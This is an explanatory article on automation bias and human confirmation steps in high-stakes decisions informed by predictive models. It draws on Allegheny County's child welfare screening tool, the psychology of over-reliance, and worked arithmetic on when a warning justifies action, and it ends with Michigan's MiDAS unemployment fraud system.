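# Automation bias and human confirmation steps in high-stakes decisions informed by predictive models

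## What automation bias and confirmation steps are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available evidence. Researchers have found it in pilots, radiologists and prescribing doctors. It becomes a public concern when an agency uses a predictive model to help decide which children's cases to investigate, whose benefits to stop or whom to detain. A predictive model is a program that uses past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is. The usual safeguard is a confirmation step, in which a named person must decide whether the model's warning justifies the action. This step is useful only if that person judges the case instead of simply accepting the warning.

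### From a phone call to a court order

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a model of this kind in its child welfare office since August 2016. Suppose a teacher calls the county about a six-year-old who comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes. This is usually a "general protective services" referral, which the county may investigate or dismiss. Call screeners look up the family's names in the county's data warehouse, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns the records into a risk score from 1 to 20.

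In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines the score as an estimate of the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it more loosely as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. These quantities differ because harm can go unseen and a court can remove a child mistakenly. A screener who reads a score of 19 as "this child is probably being hurt" has therefore misread it, even if automation bias plays no part.

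If the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software defaults to "screen in", meaning investigate. A household with a score of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven gets a "low-risk protocol", and the default is dismissal. Intake supervisors can override either default, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that they do so regularly. Its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff accepted 61 percent of the automatic screen-in flags under an earlier version of the arrangement.

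If the default stands, an investigator takes over. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it cannot directly influence the decision to open a case or to seek the child's removal. The investigator does know that the office thought the report worth investigating, and so arguably still learns something about the score. Under the state statute reproduced in Justia's *County agency requirements for general protective services* (2023), the agency has 60 days to assess the family and decide whether to accept it for services, and no agency worker may take custody of the child "without judicial authorization based on the ...".

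In an emergency, caseworkers in many counties phone a judge for a verbal order to take a child into custody, according to the Office of Children and Families in the Courts' *Entry into the Dependency Court System*. On the emergency custody form published by Pennsylvania Courts (2022), the judge either grants or denies the agency's request. Under the rule in Justia's *Pennsylvania Code*, whoever takes the child must immediately tell the guardian why and must put the notice in writing within 24 hours. A hearing must follow within 72 hours of the child's entering custody, and the parties cannot waive it under the rule in the Pennsylvania Bulletin (2017).

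A fuller hearing then settles whether the child is "dependent", that is, without proper parental care. In Dauphin County, elsewhere in the state, a hearing examiner almost always hears the evidence and sends the judge a recommendation, according to the county's *Juvenile Court Services*, so judges, too, confirm other people's conclusions. Parents can appeal, and since 2009 the state's Superior Court has handled these appeals on a fast track, which the Office of Children and Families in the Courts describes in *Expedited Appeals*. Such appeals are about evidence. In a Philadelphia case, *In the Interest of L.A* (Nichols, 2021), three judges rejected a mother's argument that the agency had no clear and convincing evidence that her child lacked proper care.

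A warning pipeline is the whole chain from data to score, alert, human review, action and appeal. A model informs a decision when its score is one item in front of a person who would have to decide anyway, like the screener who sees an 11 beside the teacher's account. It triggers an action when its output sets that action off with no human decision in between. Allegheny's high-risk protocol would trigger investigations if the county abolished the override. It is already close to doing so, because a supervisor who gives the case no thought gets the same result as one who studies it and agrees. The supervisor's review and the judge's are both confirmation steps, but if the judge does nothing, the agency gets no order.

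The distinction between informing and triggering an action matters most when the action is a legal transfer, meaning here any act that moves custody, liberty, property, money or legal status. Examples include a court order placing a child with the county, a detention, the garnishment of a worker's wages to recover an alleged overpayment, and the cancellation of a residence permit. Opening an investigation is not a legal transfer, although it can be unpleasant for the family and often leads to one. Whether a model should ever trigger a legal transfer depends partly on how many of its warnings are wrong.

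### The errors and their neighbours

The term "automation bias" comes from research in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with colleagues, on how pilots used automated aids. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) cite a 1992 simulator study in which 75 percent of pilots followed a faulty automated checklist and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent with a traditional checklist. In 1998, Mosier and her colleagues defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

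The definition takes in two kinds of error:

- A commission error is acting on a wrong output: a supervisor lets a mistaken high-risk default stand although the caller's own account shows that the allegation concerns another family.
- An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning: a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows, because no alarm sounds.

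Errors of omission and commission are harder to tell apart when software rates a case as low risk. A supervisor who wrongly dismisses a report under the low-risk protocol has failed to act, but did so because of an explicit recommendation rather than the absence of a warning.

An error of either kind is not enough to establish bias. Contrary evidence must also have been available, and Jovchevski and colleagues require that someone with the expertise proper to the role could have recognised it as contradictory. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when every other instrument agrees with it has made a mistake but is not biased. They also don't count errors made under an impossible workload as automation bias. Their hard case is Lavender, an Israeli military system that generated lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved targets after as little as a few seconds each.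 Others have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that it was wrongful use of the system to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable time to verify anything. That seems right, and by the same reasoning, if a child welfare supervisor has no time to open the file, whoever arranged the work is at fault.

Complacency overlaps with automation bias but concerns how people monitor the machine itself. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, described it as people detecting a system's malfunctions less well when it is automated than when they control it manually. For example, a nurse might stop checking whether a patient monitor is receiving data because it has worked for months.

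People also make the opposite error, under-reliance, which means discounting or ignoring correct output, as when a screener dismisses a correct high score because last week's was wrong. When it comes from distrust of machines, psychologists call it algorithm aversion, and experiments have found it in people who had just seen an algorithm make a mistake. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), a study of verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, describes a possible example from practice. The workers ignored scores in the middle of the range and focused on very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they explained the difference away by pointing to the model's reliance on old data and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match the score. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the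 tools.

That was under-reliance only if the scores they set aside were right, which a transcript of the discussion cannot show. The same caution applies to Allegheny's 61 percent, because the other 39 percent of flags may have been false alarms that careful staff caught or real dangers that they dismissed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Worry about how people work with automation predates the term "automation bias". In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks. She observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable, and automates as much as possible, still leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These include taking over when something goes wrong.

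Those moments are rare and hard, and the new job erodes the skills needed to handle them. Manual skills deteriorate without use. People recall knowledge of the process more easily the more often they use it, and they develop that knowledge only through practice with feedback. An operator with years of experience watching an automatic system may therefore be, in effect, inexperienced when an emergency occurs. Bainbridge added that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills learned under manual control, which their successors could not be expected to have.

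Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. A more fundamental problem arises when the computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough. The operator then has no clear standard for judging which decisions are acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

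Gordon Baxter and colleagues revisited the argument three decades later in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012). They concluded from published cases that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

Not all of this applies to a welfare office, where a child welfare supervisor can often make another phone call, unlike an operator who has seconds to stabilise a reactor. But the point about skill does apply. Screeners who learned to weigh a caller's story before 2016 already had that skill when they began using the tool, whereas someone hired since has only ever weighed a story alongside a score. The point about the log also applies, because a required signature or typed reason may show only that someone filled in the field.

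### Weak and strong automation bias

Competent people sometimes follow a wrong output even when contrary evidence is close at hand. Skitka and her colleagues attribute this to economy of effort, since following the output lets people skip the work of checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to overtrust, meaning more confidence in the system than its performance warrants. The findings that Jovchevski and colleagues review suggest that each explanation fits different conditions. When information took effort to obtain, the belief that computers decide better than people was only weakly related to commission errors. In earlier work by Skitka, where all the relevant data were easily accessible, the same belief strongly predicted compliance with advice that the data contradicted.

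Jovchevski and colleagues build on this to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. People show the weak form when they follow an output, or its absence, without consulting available contrary evidence, like the supervisor who never opens the case notes. They show the strong form when they know about that evidence and follow the output or its absence anyway. An example is a supervisor who reads the notes, sees that they contradict the flag and lets it stand because "the system is usually right". Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference. Deference defeats the purpose of having a person there, because the family is owed a reason based on its own case rather than on the system's general record.

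A sceptic can reply that strong bias is often good sense, because someone who is unsure of their own judgment and has a tool with a good record ought to defer to it, and will sometimes be wrong. The pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their main illustration is compatible with this view. Experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases. Of those changes, 38 made the answer worse and 29 made it better. Jovchevski and colleagues respond that whether trust is well placed depends on how the system actually performs, however confident the user feels. That is a fair definition, but it risks labelling people biased in hindsight.

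Their hypothetical example of a loan officer is more persuasive. The officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy and knows that the scoring model was trained on too few people with such incomes, but defers to its high-risk label anyway. A reviewer can identify this error before the outcome is known, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the output in this case and ignored it. Whether someone ignored such a reason is probably the more useful test for a confirmation step.

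The two forms call for different remedies. The remedy for the weak form is to get people to look, and Skitka's group found that holding participants accountable for overall accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors. This does not fix the strong form, in which the person has already looked. A log proving that the supervisor opened the file therefore rules out only the weak form. Explaining the output may make the strong form worse, as some studies have found that explanations raise trust in the system.

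For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction through two kinds of tools. "Reflection machines" are programs that prompt the user with questions about the case, such as what other interpretation would fit. "Defeaters" are built-in signals that the output may be wrong. They either cast doubt on the data behind it or display evidence for a different conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues expect both tools to help against weak bias as well, but concede that some settings lack the time for them and that staff may come to click through them as a routine.

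Neither kind of remedy works for people who accept a model's outputs to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. To an observer, this looks the same as automation bias. The remedy, if there is one, is to change who gets blamed when an override goes wrong.

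### The summary in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews research on general-purpose AI and drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It treats automation bias as a threat to human autonomy and defines it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It attributes the bias to people overlooking cues that signal an error, or regarding the system as superior to their own judgment. These causes are similar to the weak and strong forms, though the report does not use those names. In the main experiment it cites, 2,784 participants worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI.

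People show automation bias "in some contexts", and its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable. Bengio and colleagues list possible countermeasures, including greater accountability, designs that keep users mentally engaged, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its own staff rely too heavily on a system. They also report that researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice, and that there are few long-term studies.

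## The reasoning for and against letting a prediction trigger an action

Whether an agency can safely act on a model's warning depends first on the share of such warnings that are right, called the positive predictive value. This value depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate in the population. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the predicted outcome that the model flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the model does not flag. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the outcome.

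### From 10,000 cases to 650 warnings

Suppose an agency runs a model over 10,000 cases, of which 200 are real, a base rate of 2 percent. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the model flags 160 of the 200 and misses 40. With a specificity of 95 percent, it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800, or 490. About 25 percent of the 650 warnings (160) are correct.

The model's warnings are informative, since a flagged case is about twelve times as likely to be real as a case picked at random. But ordinary cases outnumber real ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them makes most of the warnings false. At a base rate of 20 percent, the same model would give 1,600 true warnings and 400 false ones, so 80 percent would be right. At 0.2 percent, it would give 16 true warnings and 499 false ones, so only 3 percent would be right.

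An agency that adopts a model built elsewhere can make serious mistakes even if the code has no errors. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Its developers used data on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. A model can also miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside test of a widely used sepsis model from the hospital software company Epic. The model raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalised patients but still missed 67 percent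 of those who had sepsis.

### What a second look adds

Suppose a reviewer checks each warning before any action is taken, and confirms 90 percent of the true warnings and 20 percent of the false ones. That leaves 144 true warnings and 98 false ones, so 60 percent of the confirmed warnings are right. A second reviewer of the same quality leaves 130 true and 20 false, so 87 percent are right. But only 130 of the 200 real cases remain, because the model missed 40 and the reviewers rejected another 30.

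Each review multiplies the odds that a warning is right by 90/20, or 4.5, but only if the reviewers' errors are independent of the model's and of each other's. The 98 false warnings that got past the first reviewer are probably the ones that look most like real cases, so the second reviewer may well confirm them too. If the second reviewer confirmed 60 percent of them instead of 20 percent, the final share of correct warnings would be 69 percent instead of 87 percent. Researchers have long treated an alarm and the person checking it as a single system for this sort of reason. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) gave an early formal analysis.

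Automation bias enters the arithmetic through the deference rate, d, the share of cases in which a reviewer accepts the output without weighing other evidence. A reviewer who would confirm a share c of warnings when really judging them will in practice confirm

d + (1 − d)c

because the d cases go straight through and the reviewer judges only the rest. At d = 0.8, the confirmation rate for true warnings rises from 90 to 98 percent, and for false warnings from 20 to 84 percent. The first review then passes 157 true warnings and 412 false ones. Only 28 percent are right, compared with 25 percent before anyone looked. The agency has paid for 650 reviews and has a signature on every file, but the step has added almost nothing.

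The formula assumes that reviewers defer equally often to true and false warnings. If they deferred mainly when the model was right, the damage would be smaller, and if they deferred mainly when a false warning looked convincing, it would be larger. Nuclear safety engineers model a similar dependence between people who check one another's work. Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that a standard method for estimating human error distinguishes five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Each level has its own equation for how likely a later action is to fail, given what came before it.

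### How sure is sure enough

The probability at which an agency should act depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly and M the cost of missing a real case. If the probability that the case is real is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)W, which is the same as saying that

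p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful transfer is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this rule to early work by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. It also notes that clinicians have not used the rule widely.

The table applies the fourfold ratio to the example, with a missed case as one unit of harm and a wrongful transfer as four. Totals are rounded to the nearest ten.

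| Rule for making transfers | Real cases acted on | Wrongful transfers | Share right | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make none | 0 | 0 | – | 200 |
| Act on every warning | 160 | 490 | 25% | 2,000 |
| One independent review | 144 | 98 | 60% | 450 |
| Two independent reviews | 130 | 20 | 87% | 150 |
| One review, d = 0.8 | 157 | 412 | 28% | 1,690 |
| Two reviews, d = 0.8 | 154 | 346 | 31% | 1,430 |

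Acting on every warning does ten times as much harm as ignoring the model. Acting after one good review still does more harm than ignoring it, and a second good review is needed to bring the total harm below 200. Adding deferential reviewers instead is impractical, because it would take 17 in a row, each deferring in 80 percent of cases, to raise the share of correct warnings above 80 percent.

The same warning can still justify an inquiry. Suppose a needless inquiry does a tenth as much harm as a missed case, and an inquiry reliably finds the danger if there is one. The threshold for an inquiry is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent, and a 25 percent warning is well above it. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without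 further tests above the upper one, and test in between, using the result to decide on treatment. If the treatment is the removal of a child, a warning that is right a quarter of the time falls between the two thresholds.

Some reviews therefore have no effect on what an agency should do, however well informed the reviewer is. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that consulting a person improves a decision only if at least one of the person's possible answers would move the probability across the threshold. They illustrated this with five radiologists, a chest X-ray model and five conditions. The radiologists' readings improved the forecasts on average, but with the threshold at 5/6, close to the 0.8 used here, no reading would have changed the best action in 18 of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition. In the worked example, one confirmation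 raises the probability from 25 to 60 percent, which is still below the threshold. An agency with a single reviewer should therefore make no transfers on this evidence, whatever the reviewer concludes. The first review is worth having because it can lead to a second, or because it restrains an agency that would otherwise act on everything.

### Harm that cannot be undone, and harm that will not wait

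Irreversibility affects how probable a case must be to justify acting, because it changes how much harm each kind of error does. If an agency can refund a wrongly garnished wage with interest within a month, the mistake may be no worse than a missed debt, which puts the threshold at 0.5. A small child wrongly placed with strangers for a year cannot get that year back, so the wrongful removal may be closer to nine times as bad as a missed case, which puts the threshold at 0.9. But a missed case can also be irreversible, most obviously when the child dies, and this lowers the threshold. Irreversibility therefore raises the threshold only when a wrongful action is harder to repair than a missed case.

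An action that comes late usually prevents less harm, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold for acting rises when treatment averts only part of the harm. If a removal after a long review prevents half as much harm as a prompt one, the benefit of acting halves and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

The other effect is on the choice between acting now and acting after a review. If an overnight review would catch every error, acting tonight risks a wrongful transfer, W, and prevents only the harm that a night's wait would do in a real case. If the wait does a tenth as much harm as a full miss, the agency should be 98 percent sure before it skips the review. If the child may not live until morning, the wait does as much harm as a miss, and the threshold is 80 percent again.

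A short, reversible hold reduces the harm of acting on a wrong prediction, so it can be triggered at a lower probability. Suppose a bank transfer looks fraudulent, the money will be unrecoverable by morning, and freezing an honest customer's payment overnight does a fifth as much harm as losing the money. The threshold for the freeze is then 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent, so a warning that is right a quarter of the time can trigger it without anyone's approval. A person must then decide in the morning whether to take further action.

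### Predicting something other than the legal question

So far, a "real" case has meant one in which the legal ground for acting is present, but models seldom predict whether it is. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, studied a screening tool in a Colorado county, built by the developers of Allegheny's tool. Like Allegheny's, its score estimates the probability that a child will be removed from home within two years. The probability is 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at the top score of 20. By the formula above, one independent confirmation would raise the 48 percent to 81 percent, but this would still be the probability of a later removal, and a judge has to decide whether the child is in danger now.

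The tool does not use the allegation that prompted the call. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. Grimon and Mills describe two ways the score can therefore conflict with state law. The law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and so has a low score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation would not meet the state's definitions of abuse or neglect.

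Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, accept the point about a similar tool in a large western county, although Vaithianathan led the development of such tools. Because the score ignores the current allegation, they write, "it lacks a legal criteria to act upon". In the tool's defence, they argue that caseworkers and judges decide on removal after examining the facts and the law much more fully than a screening team can, so a model that predicts removal may indirectly reflect some of the legal standard. That is plausible for the typical family with a given history, but it doesn't help a screening team assess what the teacher saw this week.

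Similar gaps appear elsewhere. Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions trained a fraud model on whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. This groups honest mistakes with fraud, although the difference matters a great deal in law. Wang and colleagues list a health programme whose model used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, although people with poor access to care can be very ill and have low medical costs.

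Review does not fix this if the reviewer only checks whether the forecast looks right. Suppose a quarter of the children who will later enter foster care, and all of those who will not, are in no danger today. After two good reviews, 87 percent of the confirmed forecasts are right, but only 65 percent of the children are in danger today and so meet the legal test, which is again below the 0.8 threshold. At the confirmation step, the reviewer has to judge directly whether the child meets the legal test.

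Coston proposes a statistical check that an agency can run before it deploys a model. It compares how well the model predicts an acceptable target with how well it predicts something it should not, such as race, after recalibrating the scores for each. In an illustration with admissions data, the check showed that the model predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race. Such a failure is inconclusive, and a pass applies only to the unwanted target that was tested.

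Even a correct forecast of danger doesn't show what the action will achieve. The threshold formula assumed that a transfer prevents the harm. But a model trained on past outcomes has learned what happened under past decisions. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that this is not a reliable guide to a proposed decision that would itself change the outcome. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge who sets higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely.

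### What the reviewer knows that the model does not

If a reviewer sees only the data the model used, and the model used it well, the reviewer will confirm true and false warnings at about the same rate. A confirmed warning is then about as likely to be true as an unreviewed one, and the review discards cases more or less at random. The review helps only if the reviewer has other information, such as what a caller said or what a home visit showed.

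In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested whether emergency doctors used information missing from an existing nine-input risk score when deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients whose inputs were nearly identical, swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and checked whether the decisions then fitted the outcomes less well. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the swaps should have made little difference. The real decisions fitted clearly better than the swapped ones, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. A person can therefore predict less accurately than a model and still have useful information to add. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, build on this by seeking human judgment on cases the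 model cannot distinguish.

The value of review also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a break-even rule that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. In the worked example, the model is right on 25 percent of its 650 warnings, while the independent reviewer would judge 82 percent of them correctly. But the model is right on 99.6 percent of the 9,350 cases in which it gives no warning. If the same reviewer checked those cases, they would find 36 of the 40 missed cases but wrongly flag about 1,860 others. This reviewer would therefore be a good check on commission errors, but using them to catch omission errors would make decisions much less accurate.

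Combining a person's judgment with a model's prediction does not guarantee better decisions, even when the person has extra information. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers forecasters who are all calibrated, meaning that events to which they assign 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning their forecasts into yes-or-no answers will sometimes do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one. This can happen because a supervisor who is right in 95 percent of confident judgments may be right much less often when the model disagrees. A rule can avoid this problem if the forecasts are independent, or if someone has collected data on when each party is right given the other's forecast. Agencies seldom have independent forecasts, but they could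 collect the data. The theorem also leaves reviewers one safe role, overriding the model only when they are certain, for instance because the file concerns a different family.

### The case for automatic action

Defenders of automatic action point first to the time that review takes. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a screening team has an hour for up to four referrals, or about 15 minutes each. At that rate, the two rounds of review in the worked example would take more than 220 hours of meetings, each with several people. Staff would otherwise spend that time visiting families. Fifteen minutes may also be too short for the independent judgment that the favourable figures depend on.

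Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Haim and Vaithianathan point to research on immigration, social security and food inspection in which officials differ from one another, and from their own decisions at other times, for no good reason. Alur, Laine and colleagues mention a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges gave longer sentences after the state university's football team had unexpectedly lost. Bias can be as serious as inconsistency. Among families whose screeners had no score, Grimon and Mills found that the county investigated Black children at much higher rates than others, even after allowing for underlying risk. A rule treats identical inputs identically, and critics can read it and test it on past cases before it affects anyone, which they cannot do with a supervisor's judgment. However, the rule may have learned the old bias from the records, and it would then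 apply that bias consistently.

There is also evidence that people misuse good advice. Reviewing earlier experiments, Noti and Chen (2022) report in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* that people who receive an algorithm's forecast typically still predict worse than the algorithm alone, although they could match it by copying. They are poor at telling when to override it. Haim and Vaithianathan likewise find that a screening policy based only on the score would have predicted later removals better than the staff's actual decisions did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff, because the model was built to predict removal, while the staff were applying a legal test to a new allegation. Grimon and Mills reach the opposite conclusion when they judge by children's hospital records.

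The last argument for letting a prediction trigger an action is that people facing a frightening decision may delay by waiting for more information or passing the file to a colleague, or may act too fast because of a recent scandal. If they agree on a rule in advance, when no particular child's case is at stake, they can weigh the consequences calmly and commit to following it. This argument is strongest when the warning is reliable and the situation is urgent. It is weaker when hesitation is reasonable, and people should hesitate before removing a child based on a warning with a positive predictive value of 25 percent.

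Supporters can answer that the agency should set a stricter cut-off. Suppose this lowers sensitivity to 40 percent and raises specificity to 99.8 percent. The model then gives 80 true warnings and about 20 false ones, so 80 percent are right, and automatic transfers are about as good as making none. Two independent reviews would catch 130 real cases with the same number of wrongful transfers. Some models also can't reach 80 percent at any cut-off, since even the Colorado tool's highest score meant less than an even chance of removal.

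Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a compromise in which the agency investigates a high-scoring referral unless the team overrides the score and gives reasons. This keeps the benefit of a rule agreed beforehand. But it also treats inaction as agreement, as Allegheny's defaults do, so if the team rarely overrode the score, a high score would in effect trigger an investigation.

### When each side is right

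Automatic action is justified when the probability behind a warning exceeds the threshold for that action and nothing a reviewer could learn in time, with reasonable effort, would bring it back below. The model in the example meets this condition for transfers only when the base rate is about 20 percent or more, but it can do so for a welfare check or an overnight hold at a base rate of 2 percent. The threshold is lower still when the action is a benefit, such as an extra payment that few people would mind a stranger receiving by mistake.

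Confirmation is better when the warning falls between the thresholds for inquiry and transfer, and the reviewer seldom defers to the model and has relevant facts that it lacks. For two reviewers to raise the share of correct warnings to 80 percent, each must defer in fewer than about 7 percent of cases. A slower or less independent review would need to be better still.

If one type of error is counted as four times as harmful as the other, weak human review is not a reason to automate transfers, although people sometimes argue that a rubber stamp adds only delay. Rubber-stamp review does 1,690 units of harm, compared with 2,000 for automatic transfer and 200 for making no transfers. An agency that cannot get its reviewers to judge for themselves should therefore use the warnings only to prompt inquiries, and make transfers only when it has other evidence.

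The relative weight given to a missed case and a wrongful transfer is a moral judgment, and some people would reverse it. Someone who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a wrongful transfer would set the threshold for action at 0.2, and would rather the agency acted on every warning than on none. If a wrongful transfer counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as four, automatic action does 650 units of harm and inaction does 800. One independent review would still roughly halve the harm of automatic action, to about 320 units, because a reviewer's rejection lowers the probability that a warning is correct from 25 to 4 percent, which is below the threshold. This holds only if the reviewer really judges the cases and the review does not delay help until it is too late.

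## Systems that acted without a person: what audits and inquiries found

Michigan and Australia each let software impose debts on benefit claimants without a human decision, and official reviews later found that a large share of the debts in both places had no proper basis. Automatic systems that stop trains when an earthquake begins or release aid before a flood arrives have caused much less trouble. The sophistication of the software explains little of the difference.

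### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the system cost more than $47 million and that, at about the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gave the fullest account of how MiDAS worked in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, written after the parties had exchanged evidence. He called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", sets of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded.

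The process started when a claimant's records did not match an employer's. Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Undark reports that Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

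MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. Not answering led to a default finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. According to the claimants' complaint, as recited in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the form asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, and then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with options such as "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings". Fraud depends on intent, which the program could not assess, but Lawson found that certain choices produced a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had denied any intent.

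The findings usually went through at night. Each claimant got two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. They also got a demand to repay the overpaid benefits and pay a penalty of two to four times that amount. One notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

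Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand letter and, if they didn't pay, requests to the state and federal tax authorities to intercept their refunds. The last resort was garnishing their wages. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, staff had a role in garnishment, but they checked only whether the person was behind on payments, not whether the original finding was right. The head of the collection unit had no power to stop the proceedings.

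### Notices that people did not see

Much of the harm came from treating people who didn't respond as guilty of fraud. MiDAS searched records going back six years, and its questionnaires often arrived in online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Many had also moved before the letters came. Phoning rarely helped. According to Undark, the state auditor found that about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of his alleged fraud only when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He declared bankruptcy before a judge dismissed the charge.

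Responding promptly did not always prevent collection. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was unresolved. In September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and returned the money.

Some plaintiffs' cases are less clear. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails. Kristen Mendyk conceded that she had mistakenly misreported her wages and that she was responsible for keeping her address up to date. In the 2023 appeal ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges noted that the agency had sent notices to all four remaining plaintiffs, and that each could have appealed before losing any money. They ruled for two agency supervisors because no clearly established law forbade this process, but did not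 decide whether the notices were constitutional.

### The warnings inside the agency

Several people had suggested a different design or pointed out errors while the system was running. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the system, so even this design made it easier to agree. CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded".

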